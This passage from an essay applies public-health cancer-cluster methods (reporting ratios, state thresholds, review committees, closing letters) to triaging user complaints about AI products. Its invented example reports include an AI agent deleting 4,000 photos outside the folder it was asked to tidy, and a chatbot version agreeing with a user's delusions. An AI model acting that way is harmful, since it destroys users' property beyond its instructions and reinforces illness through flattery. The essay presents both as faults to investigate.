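| All other AI products | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 | 2% |

The ratio of the two shares, the *proportional reporting ratio*, is 6% divided by 2%, or 3.0, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 4.1. The regulator doesn't need to know how many people use chatbot A to calculate this. If its use doubled, reports about doses and reports about everything else would both tend to double, and the share would stay at 6%. The share would also stay the same if chatbot A's users were quicker to complain, as long as this applied equally to every kind of problem.

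The ratio can still mislead because it depends on reports that have nothing to do with the harm in question. If the company behind chatbot A introduces a confusing new subscription and gets another 1,000 complaints about billing, the share of complaints about doses drops to 3% and the ratio to 1.5, although the chatbot's medical advice is as dangerous as before. If the company instead fixes a bug that had caused 500 of the original complaints, the ratio rises to 6.0. Leaving out reports that don't concern harm removes most of this problem.

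Publicity raises the ratio. If a news story about chatbot A's dosage errors brings in 120 extra reports of them, the ratio rises to 8.0 even though no one else has been hurt. The regulator should calculate the ratio separately for the weeks before the story appeared.

An app that gives health advice will attract more complaints about doses than one that writes computer code, even if its advice is excellent, so the fair comparison is with other health apps. But many apps run on the same few models. If every health app in the comparison gives the same wrong dose because they share a model, the ratio will be close to 1.0 and won't reveal the fault. Grouping the reports by underlying model, where the regulator knows it, would help detect such faults.

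The problem of multiple comparisons is larger here. With 50 products and 40 types of harm, investigators would calculate 2,000 ratios, and at the usual 95% level about 50 would look high by chance. A widely used rule of thumb in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least two, and a statistical test. That is enough to choose which reports to read first, but a ratio of 3.0 doesn't mean that chatbot A is three times as dangerous as its competitors.

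A developer can't make this comparison across companies, because it sees only complaints about its own models. It can compare one version of its model with earlier versions, and it should also calculate the rate of complaints per user, since it knows how many people used each version.

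## Choosing the criteria for going further

An excess of cases that would rarely occur by chance may still have no cause that anyone can find or remove, so health departments weigh other evidence along with the number of cases. CDC gives them a form with ten questions for this, and some states have their own thresholds. An AI company can borrow from both, but it should not copy the gaps in the federal form.

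### The ten questions on the federal form

CDC's *Decision Making Form for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* has six yes-or-no questions about the cancers and four about the environment. The table gives a shortened version of each question, with a caution.

| | Question | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there more cases than expected? | By chance alone, roughly half of all areas will have more |
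| 2 | Is the difference statistically significant? | In a small area it often won't be, even if the risk has doubled |
| 3 | Do one or a few years account for the excess, or has the rate risen? | Some year always has the most cases |
| 4 | Are cancer deaths high or unusual? | Many deaths but few diagnoses may mean that people can't get care |
| 5 | Are the cases concentrated in one part of the area? | So are the houses |
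| 6 | Do the cancers share causes, and are they elevated here or nearby? | These are two questions with one box |
| 7 | Has anyone raised an environmental concern as a possible cause? | A Yes records a worry, which may be mistaken |
| 8 | Is there a plausible route from the contaminant to these cancers? | Someone has to know which contaminant, and how people met it |
| 9 | Does research suggest that contaminants play a role in these cancers? | For lung cancer the answer is Yes in every town |
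| 10 | What is the latency period, and does it fit the dates of exposure? | The dates of exposure are often unknown |

The official then follows whichever of three instructions apply:

- If all ten answers are No, the department closes the inquiry.
- If the answer to question 1 is Yes and so is any answer from 2 to 6, the department assesses the cancers further. It might map them, redraw the area or period, review the individual cases, or involve a cancer prevention program.
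- If any answer from 7 to 10 is Yes, the department considers the environmental information "during the additional assessment", or brings in another agency, such as the local water department.

None of these instructions opens a study of causes. They only settle whether the department keeps looking.

### Gaps in the federal rule

Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Only one, ten Noes, closes the inquiry, and 496 lead to further assessment of the cancers. Another 495 include a Yes about the environment but don't meet the condition for assessing the cancers. In those cases, the official is supposed to consider the environmental information during an additional assessment, but the form doesn't call for one, so the only option left is the other agency.

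The remaining 32 sets of answers get no instruction. Many of them would seldom occur, but a Yes to question 1 alone is very common. A town with 14 cases where the state's rates predict 11, and no other sign of a problem, would give that answer, as would a great many towns with nothing wrong. Another set without an instruction describes a town where the rate has risen for several years but the number of cases does not yet exceed the expected number.

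Question 7 causes the most trouble in practice, because a resident can turn the answer into a Yes by naming a suspected cause. Up to 60% of the requests in Trumbo's 1997 survey named one, so they would have failed the test, which requires every answer to be No, before anyone checked the registry. If a caller blames a phone mast for three unrelated cancers and every other answer is No, the form, read literally, still does not let the official close the inquiry.

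There is still a good reason to ask the question, because CDC advises that responding to an environmental concern may be important even when the cancers have no plausible connection with it. A leaking fuel tank, for example, needs attention whether or not it caused anyone's cancer. The department could handle this better by closing the two matters separately, answering the concern about the cancers and making a referral for the tank.

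The second instruction lets through many false alarms. If each of questions 2 to 6 has an independent 10% chance of a misleading Yes, at least one will be Yes 41% of the time. If question 1 is equally likely to be Yes or No, about a fifth of areas with no local cause would go on to further assessment. That is acceptable if the next step is an afternoon of mapping, but not if it costs a year's budget. Officials can't use question 2 to filter out these false alarms, because statistical significance should not be the deciding factor.

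### New Jersey: what "or" means

The New Jersey Department of Health wrote in its 2017 protocol that it rarely calculates SIRs, and does so only under these circumstances:

- there are at least five cases of an uncommon adult cancer, or at least three of a childhood cancer (related types count together);
- there is a plausible reason to suspect more than normal fluctuation;
- the patients' ages, dates of diagnosis and time in the area could fit a common factor; OR
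- community concern is high.

The only word joining the four criteria is the "OR" before the last, so in ordinary English any one of them is enough. But a department that rarely does the analysis may have meant that the first three must all hold, with community concern as a separate reason to go further. Five cases of an uncommon cancer among people who had just moved to the area, for example, would qualify only under the first reading.

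The New Jersey Department of Health's *Cancer Cluster Response Flowchart* (2017), issued five months later, puts "OR" between all the conditions, which supports the loose reading. Under that reading, a worried and well-organized neighborhood can get an SIR without any unusual cases, while a quiet one with four cases might not. New Jersey could accept this because an SIR takes few resources once a registry exists. The protocol is far stricter about case-control studies, which must meet ten conditions at once, including enough cases, a documented route from the hazard to the residents, and funding.

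The New Jersey Department of Health's *Frequently Asked Questions on Cancer Clusters*, which links to a form dated May 2026, describes a different order of work. Staff must establish that a contaminant reached people before they calculate a standardized incidence ratio (SIR), and they then count only cancers with a known link to that contaminant. It is unclear whether this replaces the 2017 protocol.

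The change matters in Keyport. *NJ health officials confirm probe of potential 'cancer cluster' in Keyport* (Stainton, 2026) reports that a resident there had listed 41 people with various cancers, 28 of them on one street near a former landfill. Under the flowchart, the level of concern alone would have justified calculating an SIR. But the New Jersey Department of Health's *Update on Keyport Sanitary Landfill at Aeromarine Industrial Park* (2026) says the "first critical step" is to find out whether contamination has left the site, and the consultants had six months to take samples. Testing first avoids a count that nobody could interpret, but it makes residents wait, and soil samples taken in 2026 may reveal little about what people breathed in 1985.

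### Oregon and Arkansas

The Oregon Health Authority looks for at least five cases of an uncommon cancer, or of cancers with a shared known cause, in a defined area and period. It counts 11 cancers as common because together they made up about 75% of the state's cases in 2023. The list includes leukemia, one of the cancers parents most often worry about. Staff who applied the list literally would treat three cases of leukemia in children the same way as three cases of prostate cancer in retirees.

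Oregon usually does not analyze cancer rates if environmental agencies are already dealing with a known contaminant, reasoning that the result would not protect anyone. A case in Portland supports this reasoning. In 2016, after a study of moss had found cadmium near a glass factory, an air monitor measured cadmium and arsenic above health benchmarks, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Past Cancer Data Inquiries*. The agency compared cancer rates in parts of the city and found that lung and bladder cancer rates were generally as expected from 1999 to 2013. The cancer registry did not record the skin cancers that arsenic causes. Nobody could have concluded from those rates that the air was safe, and a high rate would only have confirmed that the cadmium had to be removed.

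Arkansas has the highest numerical threshold. In its protocol, Ramirez Aguilar writes that an SIR over 4, a confidence interval that excludes 1.0, and at least ten cases that might share a cause should together encourage a move to Phase 3, where the state considers a study. The wording comes from an example in CDC's 2013 guidelines. CDC also gave an example for closing an inquiry, which was an SIR under 2 with a confidence interval that includes 1.0, or fewer than ten cases, together with little evidence that the suspected contaminant causes that cancer. CDC added that clusters with moderate excesses, small numbers or rare cancers are the hardest to decide, and most suspected clusters involve at least one of these.

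The middle condition in Arkansas is redundant, because any area that meets the other two also meets it. With ten cases and an SIR just over 4, the interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.9, and more cases would make it narrower. The other two conditions are hard to meet. In an area with 2.4 expected cases, a hazard that doubled the risk would produce ten or more cases only 2.5% of the time, and one that tripled it would do so 19% of the time.

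### One cluster in three states

Suppose eight adults in a town have had brain cancer in ten years. Residents blame a solvent that leaked into private wells. The state's environmental agency has confirmed the leak, supplied bottled water and begun a cleanup. The evidence that the solvent causes brain cancer is weak. A calculation would give 3.2 expected cases and an SIR of 2.5, with an interval of 1.1 to 4.5.

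| | Would it calculate the SIR? | Would the result lead toward a study? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2017 flowchart | Yes, because there are at least five cases of an uncommon cancer | Officials would consider one, but it would probably fail for lack of cases and a firm hypothesis |
| New Jersey, current FAQ | Probably not, because the solvent has no established link to brain cancer | No |
| Oregon | Usually not, because an agency is already dealing with the solvent | No |
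| Arkansas | Yes | Not by the numerical threshold, but yes by the federal form |

Arkansas's protocol can lead to two answers because it also adopts the federal rule, and lists a Yes to question 1 plus any other Yes about the cancers as grounds for continuing to Phase 3. In this case, the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both Yes. The protocol doesn't specify which test takes precedence, so two conscientious officials could reach opposite decisions.

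If the eight adults were instead three children with leukemia, where 0.5 cases were expected, the SIR would be 6, and chance would produce three or more cases about 1.4% of the time. The cluster would meet New Jersey's 2017 threshold. It would fail Oregon's criteria on both the number of cases and the type of cancer, and it would fail Arkansas's threshold because it has fewer than ten cases.

New Jersey's 2017 rules favor giving worried residents a number. Oregon's rules favor investigating only where the answer could change what somebody does, and Arkansas's threshold favors avoiding studies that find nothing. An AI company also has to choose among these priorities, and it should do so openly, because copying a threshold from elsewhere means adopting the priorities behind it.

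### Criteria for reports about AI

The same considerations apply to AI: how many people report a problem, whether anyone can explain it, whether the dates fit, and whether someone is already fixing it. People screening AI reports can also try to make the event happen again, which isn't possible with cancer.

Two episodes at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and the programming assistant Claude Code, show how these criteria work. Users complained about worse answers rather than injuries, but the company later published the causes and their dates.

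*Number of reports.* The first of three faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* began on August 5, 2025, and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Early complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. If a company normally gets 1,000 complaints a week about poor answers, chance moves that number by about 32 either way, so a fault that adds 20 will not be noticeable in the total. But one of Anthropic's faults put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and even three complaints about that would stand out. The minimum number of reports should therefore depend on how often people make that complaint when nothing is wrong, just as a few cases of a very rare cancer deserve more attention than a few of a common one.

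The reports also have to be independent. If 15 people write in after reading the same viral post, staff should count only those who can give a date and a conversation of their own.

According to Oregon Health Authority's *Public Health Response to Community Cancer Clusters* (2014), Oregon weighs biological plausibility at every stage and does not pursue reports of cancers with no known link to each other or to a contaminant. This saves a lot of work, but it can only recognize causes that are already known. Between 2008 and 2012, West Salem had more cases than expected of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. No environmental contaminant is known to cause it, according to the agency's *West Salem Osteosarcoma Final Report*, so a strict plausibility test would have ended the inquiry before anyone counted the cases. The state did count them, but did not have enough information to identify a cause.

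Plausibility should carry less weight for AI reports than for cancer clusters, because engineers regularly find faults that nobody would have thought of. One fault at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run earlier and whether debugging tools were switched on. Staff can safely reject reports of impossible events, such as a claim that a chatbot without email access sent an email. Otherwise, a plausible explanation should count in a report's favor, but its absence should count only slightly against the report.

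*Timing.* A cancer diagnosed before the patient moved to the area cannot have a local cause, and a bad answer given on Monday cannot come from an update released on Tuesday. Comparing dates is a quick and very reliable way to rule out a cause, but it is much less reliable for confirming one. If a company changes its product every three days, a rise in complaints that begins on a random day has a two in three chance of starting on the day of a change or the day after. The company can also miss a real connection. When complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not at first link them to a routine change made that day in how it spread requests across servers.

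Investigators get better evidence by comparing users who received a change with users who had not yet received it, and by checking whether complaints stop when the company reverses the change. Both require a dated list of every change, including those that engineers consider too minor to announce. Slow harms are harder to link to a particular change. If someone's health declines over four months of conversations, several updates will fall within that period.

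A rule that closes any complaint staff cannot reproduce can close correct ones. In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become less capable. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The causes were three changes, made on March 4, March 26 and April 16. One contained a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it from the engineers.

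Reproducing a reported fault is strong evidence that it is real, and Anthropic credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples. A company can also act without reproducing the fault. In 2025, Anthropic reversed a change to its Sonnet 4 model that it suspected of causing a fault, although it never managed to reproduce the fault. Health departments have no equivalent way to undo a recent change. Where reversing a change is easy and safe, it may take less effort than deciding whether to investigate.

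Oregon's reason for skipping a rate analysis applies well to a fault the company is already fixing. If engineers know why a chatbot gives a wrong dose and have scheduled a correction, a second inquiry into the cause is wasteful. But staff may wrongly attribute new complaints to the old fault. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives at first attributed complaints about Claude Code to changes the company had already announced. They were partly right, because one of the three causes was an announced change meant to reduce delays. But staff who marked every complaint "known" on that basis would have missed the bug that erased the model's reasoning.

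To qualify as known, a fault should have a named owner and a date for the fix, and it should explain what the user saw and when. New reports of the fault still go into the count, since they show how many people it has affected. If reports keep arriving after the fix, either the fix didn't work or there is another fault.

### A rule with no gaps

Each instruction on the federal form covers only certain combinations of answers, and some combinations have no instruction. Asking the questions in a fixed order avoids this gap because each answer either ends the review or leads to the next question.

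1. **Could this be a grave event?** If so, a person reads the report the same day, and question 3 does not apply.
2. **Does a known fault explain it?** If so, add it to that fault's record and check whether users need protection before the fix arrives. If not, continue.
3. **Have at least five people reported it independently?** Fewer will do if the complaint almost never occurs otherwise. If there are too few, close the report, keep it in the log and recount every week.
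4. **Does a plausible mechanism, the timing or a successful test point to a fault in the system?** If at least one does, open an investigation. If none does, close the report and look again when new ones arrive. Staff close a grave report at this point only after reading the conversation or establishing that they can't get it.

Oregon and New Jersey both use a threshold of five, but that number has no special meaning for AI. A company that receives thousands of reports a week, like the chatbot company in the earlier example of grouping, may need 20. It should test the rule on a few months of old reports to see how many would have passed and whether the reports of faults it later confirmed are among them.

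### When one report is enough

A minimum count makes sense for cancer because investigators usually can't determine the cause from one case. A tumor caused by contaminated water looks like any other, so they can only tell that something is wrong by comparing the number of cases with the number expected. With AI, a single transcript can be enough to show that a fault exists, and more transcripts would only help the company estimate how common it is.

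Health departments don't wait for a minimum number of cases either when they find people in danger. As soon as New Jersey confirms an exposure, it takes steps to reduce or stop it, for instance by telling residents to drink bottled water. The state warns in its FAQ that a community with a real exposure may never have a visible excess of cancer. Oregon requires no minimum number of cases to evaluate a suspected hazard, and its evaluations also cover hazards that do not cause cancer. Arkansas's protocol excludes infectious disease outbreaks and bioterrorism, which call for a faster response. Departments use the minimum count to decide whether to study the cause of the cancers, and they can act to stop an exposure before making that decision.

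Three kinds of report should therefore skip the count. The first is a report of a death in which the system may have played a part, because death is irreversible and the company may be able to prevent another. The second is one of child sexual abuse, because a single image or conversation is evidence and the child may still be in danger. The third is one of a fault that a single case can prove and that could seriously harm others, such as a chatbot recommending a fatal dose, even if nobody took it.

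The objection is that too many reports will be marked urgent. People quickly learn which words get a reply, and some reports that mention a death will have nothing to do with AI. Among a large chatbot's users, 1,350 suicides are expected each week. If one in 100 of the families wrote in, the company would receive 13 or 14 such reports a week even if the chatbot had no effect. Amazon's reports to the CyberTipline show how badly unusable reports can clog a channel meant for grave ones. Time spent on hopeless reports marked urgent delays the response to real ones.

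Another, less obvious problem is that a single death attracts attention, while 60 people who received the same dangerous advice about a medicine may not, even though that advice could kill more people if nobody corrects it.

These are good reasons to keep the exception narrow, but not to drop it. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 weekly reports mention something grave. A full check of each takes two hours, or 60 hours in total. If people learn that grave reports get a full check and the number rises to 300, the checks take 600 hours, or 15 full-time staff. But a first reading of 15 minutes for each of the 300 takes only 75 hours, about two people's work, and staff can reserve the full check for reports that describe an actual event. It also helps to leave an "urgent" box off the reporting form and to judge each report by what the person says happened.

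The exception for grave reports should waive only the count requirement. Staff must still confirm that the conversation took place, and they must still reject a report of a death if the person had never used the product. The company should also record how many reports it treated as grave and how many of those were confirmed. If only one in 50 is confirmed, the definition of grave may be too broad, though that rate may be acceptable for reports of deaths.

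### Three reports

These invented reports reach the same company in one week.

| | Wrong tax deadline | Psychotic episode | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grave? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Known fault? | No | No | Yes, with a fix due in nine days |
| 3. Independent reports | 1 | 1, but the minimum does not apply | 1, added to 3 already on record |
| 4. Evidence of a fault | Staff get the same error in 3 of 20 attempts | The new version agrees with delusions more often than the old one | The log contains the command |
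| Result | Close and recount weekly | Investigate the chatbot's behavior | Add to the existing record and restrict deletion today |

A chatbot told a woman that her tax return was due on May 15 instead of April 15. She checked and filed on time. Staff can reproduce the error, but the report stops at question 3 because nobody was hurt and nobody else has complained. The company's product team should still get a note, since correcting an error doesn't require an investigation. The answer to question 3 would change if 30 people reported the error in the first week of April, or if the chatbot had instead doubled the dose of a heart medicine, even if she had noticed in time.

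The second report comes from a woman whose brother, aged 24, spent two weeks in hospital with psychosis. She writes that he had talked to the chatbot every night and that it agreed his neighbors were sending him signals. Staff preserve his conversations at once, but the account is his, so they need his permission to read them. While they wait for it, they write 30 test conversations in which a user describes similar beliefs. The current version of the chatbot agrees with the user in 12 of them and the previous version in two, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

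When the brother gives permission, the log shows that he had mentioned the signals a month before the current version came out. The old version suggested that he see a doctor, and the new one told him he was perceptive. The update therefore did not start his illness, although it may have made it worse. No one can prove from one case that it did, since many people develop psychosis without a chatbot. Without settling that question, the company can still investigate why the new version agrees with delusions and how many users it has answered this way, and consider whether to bring back the old one in the meantime.

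In the third report, a photographer asked an AI agent to tidy one folder, and it deleted 4,000 pictures from another. There was no backup. The log contains both the instruction and the delete command, so this single report proves the fault even though staff fail to reproduce it in 20 attempts. Staff still need to read the instruction closely, because "clear out anything old", unlike "sort the June folder", could be read as permission to delete files.

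Engineers already know about this fault from three earlier reports, and a fix is due in nine days, so no new investigation is necessary under question 2. But the agent could delete someone else's work tomorrow, and adding the report to a list won't prevent that. Until the fix is ready, the company should make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, just as New Jersey gives advice about bottled water before the cleanup is finished.

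## Making the decision and answering the person who reported

Written criteria can't settle every report. Arkansas's two tests gave opposite results for the eight brain cancers, so somebody would have to choose between them and explain the choice to the residents. Arkansas and Oregon both leave such choices to a committee.

### The committees in Arkansas and Oregon

Arkansas's Chronic Disease Cluster Investigation Team has six members: the deputy chief medical officer or the state's chronic disease director, the head of the epidemiology branch, an environmental epidemiologist, a statistician, and the cancer registry's director and its surveillance manager. If the team runs into difficulty, the health department can form an Expert Advisory Panel from the holders of seven senior posts, all within the department, including the state epidemiologist, the chief science officer and the secretary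 of health.

One member of the team takes the call, logs it and looks up the cancer statistics for the area. In Phase 2, one member can also confirm the diagnoses and calculate the SIR, but the whole team answers the ten questions on the federal form and decides whether to close the report. In Phase 3, the panel helps judge whether a study is feasible and how to design it.

The protocol is less clear about Phase 1, where most reports end. In the overview, Ramirez Aguilar lets one member close a report. In the detailed instructions, the team decides and the member only tells the caller. The two parts also differ on who decides that a study isn't feasible (the panel in the overview, the team in the instructions). In a department with nine calls a year, staff can settle this by talking to each other. In a company that closes hundreds of reports a week, some staff would follow one version and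 some the other, so its procedure should name one person or group for each decision.

Oregon's Cancer Inquiries Review Team looks at the type of cancer, the dates, the people affected, and whether the situation fits the national definition of a possible cluster. It then either recommends a formal analysis of cancer rates or closes the inquiry. The Oregon Health Authority's page about cancer inquiries doesn't list the team's members, so a resident worried about well water can't tell from it whether anyone on the team knows about wells.

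### What a group adds, and what it costs

A group knows more than any one reviewer. The registry's director may know that diagnoses rose because a laboratory started sending its records electronically, and the environmental epidemiologist may know which streets share a water main. An AI company would want an engineer who knows what changed in the product that week, a clinician who can judge whether a dose was dangerous, and someone from customer support who has read thousands of complaints.

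A group is also harder to pressure. In 2021 a workgroup of 11 health department staff with experience of suspected clusters reviewed the federal guidelines. *Review of the 2013 CDC/CSTE Cancer Cluster Investigation Guidelines* (Hutton, 2022) reports their concern that departments which wait for complaints can end up ranking investigations by how vocal a community is instead of by the evidence. An official who takes a dozen angry calls may give in or become stubborn. Five colleagues who did not take the calls can review the file more calmly, though they may also find it easier to forget the person who made the report.

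The main drawback is the staff time required. If six people spend an hour each on a report, the nine inquiries a year that CDC found in an average state take 54 hours. If six people at an AI company spent ten minutes each on 1,000 reports a week, they would need 1,000 hours a week, equivalent to 25 full-time staff. A company's committee therefore has to decide about groups of reports rather than individual ones. In the earlier example, nine groups had at least 20 events. At 20 minutes per group, the committee could review them in a three-hour meeting, which would take 18 hours of staff time.

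Committees can also be inconsistent, particularly when there is more than one. Slavik and Yiannakoulias (2023), in *Investigating reports of cancer clusters in Canada*, interviewed 15 officials from nine jurisdictions, counting the federal government as one. Three of the nine followed no formal protocol. One official would not investigate until every patient had made contact to confirm the diagnosis, while others began with a rough comparison of observed and expected rates, so the same cases could evidently lead to a study in one province and only a letter in another. Another official had resorted to an email list to find out which guidelines colleagues in the same jurisdiction were using.

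A record of past decisions helps with this. *Recommendations for Updating CDC/CSTE Cancer Cluster Investigation Guidelines* (2022), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), proposes a searchable national database of cluster investigations. ASTHO mainly wants it for research into possible links between hazards and cancers, but a committee could use a similar record to see how it handled the last similar complaint. Members should also write down their own views before the discussion starts. Otherwise the most senior person speaks first and the others adopt that view.

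A company can also make reports harder to close than to pass on by requiring two reviewers to agree before closing one. If each reviewer gets 20% of decisions wrong, independently of the other, the pair will wrongly close 4% of the reports that point to a real fault, compared with 20% for one reviewer. They will also pass on 36% of harmless reports instead of 20%. Colleagues who share an office tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A second reviewer is still worthwhile for reports of serious harm, but probably not for minor complaints such as wrong opening hours.

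### When the company reviews complaints about itself

Health departments are seldom suspected of causing the cancers they review, but the staff in Hutton's workgroup still wanted someone else to check their decisions. They recommended that an independent group of scientists review whether each inquiry should go further, so that residents would have more confidence in the answer and departments could defend it. They thought a single state might have too few cases to keep such a group busy, but the country as a whole might have enough. The federal guidelines that followed suggest that a committee of outside experts review the design of a study. By then the department has already decided to go ahead, so the committee can't help a resident whose report was closed.

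An AI company has a much stronger reason than a health department to want outside review, because it saves money each time it closes a report. An investigation may delay a release or lead to a lawsuit, and a letter admitting that the chatbot gave a dangerous dose could be used against the company in court. Even when acting in good faith, people who have spent two years building a product will find it easy to believe that the user misread the answer.

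There are four possible arrangements, and a company or a legislature can combine them.

An internal team can act fastest. It can read the reported conversation before the company deletes it, question the engineers, and get a faulty update withdrawn the same day. The company can reduce the conflict of interest by having the team report to the board instead of the head of the product, and by requiring written reasons whenever the team closes a report. But outsiders would have no independent way to check that the company followed these rules.

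The company could add outside members to the team, such as a pharmacist and somebody from a patients' organization. They would know things that engineers don't, and they would make it harder to suppress an awkward report. However, the company would choose them, pay them and bind them to confidentiality. If they met only once a month, some of the conversations would also be gone before they saw the file. They would need fixed terms, the right to choose which closed files to read, and the right to publish a disagreement.

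A regulator has no product to protect, can compare complaints about different companies, and can order changes. Its main disadvantage is not having the company's logs. Regulators also face pressure, especially where the company is a large local employer.

The last option is an independent body like the one Hutton's workgroup wanted. Several developers could share it, as the states would have done, and it could hold them all to the same standard. It would need a legal right to see users' conversations, with their consent, and it would probably take weeks per case. That makes it better for appeals and borderline decisions than for daily work.

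Some developers already let outsiders in to evaluate AI models and their risks. Anthropic gave staff of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, access to the company in October 2026, and OpenAI took on embedded assessors in November. There is no public indication that either arrangement covers complaints from users, so we can't assume that an outsider has looked at why a company closed one. An agreement that did cover complaints should allow the company to remove only two things from the outsiders' reports: personal details and anything that would help people misuse the product.

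An internal team should probably decide first, because logs are kept for only a limited time, and an outside body should be able to overrule it. Anyone who reported a death or serious injury could appeal to the outside body, which would see the whole file.

### How health departments close a report

When all ten answers on the federal form are No, Foster and colleagues advise the department to send the resident a written report or letter. It should contain:

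- background on the pattern of cancer in the area, including rates
- how the department looked into the inquiry
- what it found about the cancers in question
- the known risk factors for those cancers
- what the department plans to do next
- a note on routine monitoring and follow-up

The department then includes that cancer and area in its regular checks of registry data and keeps in touch with the resident, for instance by publishing more local figures on its website. If a neighborhood or an organized group made the inquiry, the department should consider presenting the results at a community meeting before telling the press.

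This is a good list for explaining a decision, since it covers what the department did and what it will watch. But it leaves out how residents could challenge the decision, including what new facts would lead the department to change it.

Arkansas uses the same six items for reports that it closes in Phase 2. In Phase 1, a member of the team explains the decision to the caller, covering how common the cancer is, how causes differ between cancers, and how rates go up and down by chance. The team closes the inquiry if the caller is satisfied; otherwise, the caller gets a written explanation. This reduces the number of letters, but people have to object to get anything in writing, and those who are used to arguing with officials will object more often.

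Under the New Jersey Department of Health's 2017 protocol, staff write to everyone who calls. The letter summarizes the telephone conversation, so the caller can correct a wrong street or diagnosis before anyone relies on it. It also briefly explains what scientists know about the cancers, invites the caller to get in touch again with more information, and includes a feedback form. The local health officer gets a copy.

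New Jersey also keeps monitoring some communities after deciding against a study. If a community has a high SIR but does not meet the criteria for going further, staff repeat the analysis every two to three years to see whether the numbers still look like chance. Each time, they consider the results and how worried people are in deciding whether to continue.

For a rare cancer, one repeat will settle very little. Suppose a town had 12 cases in ten years when state rates predicted six. Over the next three years, it would average 1.8 new cases with a normal risk and 3.6 with a doubled risk. The chance of four or more new cases would be 11% with a normal risk and 48% with a doubled one. Four new cases would therefore strengthen the suspicion of a raised risk but not prove it, and three would leave the question open.

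### Why callers feel dismissed

For the 2022 guidelines, CDC and a sister agency held seven online focus groups and three interviews with people from affected communities. Foster and colleagues describe the lesson only in general terms: communities and the departments that investigate their concerns need to trust each other. They advise officials to listen before dismissing anything, give every caller a date for the next contact, and involve residents in decisions. *Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (2024) presents the guidelines' advice on trust, named contacts and community advisory committees as a response to limitations that communities and health departments had raised. The advice is sensible, but these accounts don't show how often people felt ignored or which remedy they cared about most.

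The Canadian interviews are more specific, although they give only the officials' view of how the public responded. Officials in four of the 13 interviews thought people had responded well overall. Officials in six described the response as mixed and in two as mostly negative, and the question did not apply in the remaining interview. Part of the reason may be that officials and callers want different things. Officials in 11 interviews said the purpose of communication was to educate the public, while only five interviews mentioned addressing people's concerns. Only three included the reason for investigating or not investigating among the main messages. A leaflet about sunscreen and smoking does not answer a caller who asks why four neighbors have leukemia.

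One of the Canadian officials thought that being open about each step behind the decision had contributed to a good response, even though no study followed. Another saw trust improve after an outside organization took over running public meetings and officials attended as participants. These are single experiences, but neither approach would be hard to try.

Listening matters partly because investigations rarely find a cause. Simpson, Truant and Resnick (2014) draw on oral histories from Frederick, Maryland, in *Stop and listen to the people*. They argue that cluster investigations often increase fear for this reason, and that officials concentrate on population data at the expense of listening. Hutton adds that expectations rise once a department calculates an SIR, because residents take the calculation as a sign that something is wrong. The workgroup wanted departments to explain at the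 start that most inquiries go no further and that stopping is not a failure.

People also lose trust when an official answer contradicts what they have felt. In *Residents' experiences during a hydrogen sulfide crisis in Carson, California*, people with headaches and breathing problems describe hearing on the news that the smell had no effect on health. Some began to wonder whether they were exaggerating. The Carson case involved a chemical odor rather than a suspected cluster, but an AI company can easily make the same mistake. It may tell people they were not harmed when it usually has evidence only that it found no fault in its system.

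A recent dispute in Texas shows how a health department can do the analysis and still lose people's trust. In 2024, the state studied cancer in a 250-square-mile industrial area east of Houston at the request of Jackie Medcalf, who runs a local environmental group. Public Health Watch's *A Community Burdened by Chemical Waste Is Demanding Cancer Data* reports that the state found 304 cases of leukemia where it expected 97. That is an SIR of 3.1, with an interval of about 2.8 to 3.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One epidemiologist said the figure was either a systematic error or a reason to mobilize the whole state.

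The department put the study online on February 6, 2025, and told Medcalf five days later. Unlike a similar study in 2015, it had no section on next steps, which in the earlier study had included plans to consult experts and a community representative. Ketki Patel, who led the new study, later told reporters that a threefold excess was not high enough for an in-depth investigation and that the state would monitor those cancers. Arkansas also sets a high threshold, an SIR over 4. But residents had to learn Patel's reasoning from the press.

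The department also refused to release figures for the 65 census tracts in the area, saying that small numbers are unreliable and could identify patients. This argument has some merit for leukemia, where the 304 cases average fewer than five per tract, but it is much weaker for lung cancer, where the 1,218 cases average about 19. In 2015 the state had handled this problem by publishing tract figures only where an excess was statistically significant and the count was large enough.

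Officials declined invitations to two community meetings in April 2025, citing short notice and the legislative session. Taylor (2026) reports in *Community demands transparency as Texas DSHS skips air pollution meeting* that they also missed a meeting of about 60 people in early 2026, where the organizers marked their place with an empty chair and a balloon. Medcalf has asked publicly what the state is hiding. The state may be hiding nothing, but a department that doesn't explain its decision or come to the meeting leaves residents to supply their own explanation. ASTHO points out that some residents will already distrust officials because of how authorities have treated their community in the past.

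### What an AI company should send

The first reply should be an acknowledgement, which software can send within a minute. It should give the person a report number, a copy of what they wrote, and a date by which they will hear more. It should also confirm whether the company has saved the conversation, since that is the evidence most likely to disappear. If the report mentions a death or someone in danger, an employee should write the reply instead, because a cheerful automatic message to a bereaved parent would do more damage than a delay of a few hours.

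The closing letter takes more thought. Here is one for the woman whose chatbot gave the wrong tax deadline:

> You wrote to us on March 3 because our chatbot said your tax return was due on May 15. We are closing your report for now. With your permission, we read the conversation. You were right that the date was wrong. It should have been April 15. We asked the same question 20 more times and got the wrong date three times. We don't know why this happens. We have not opened an investigation, because you filed on time and nobody else has reported this error. We have passed the error to the team that corrects the chatbot's answers. We will count reports of it every week until the end of September. If four more people report it, we will reopen your case and write to you. You can also reopen it by sending us new information, such as a penalty notice. If you disagree with our decision, you can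 ask for a review by someone who had no part in it.

The letter covers most of the items in the federal guidelines and adds one they lack, an explanation of what would reopen the case. It also includes a sentence admitting that the chatbot was wrong. The company's lawyers may object to that sentence, but the woman who made the report can read the conversation on her own screen, and denying the error would hurt the company more than it would help.

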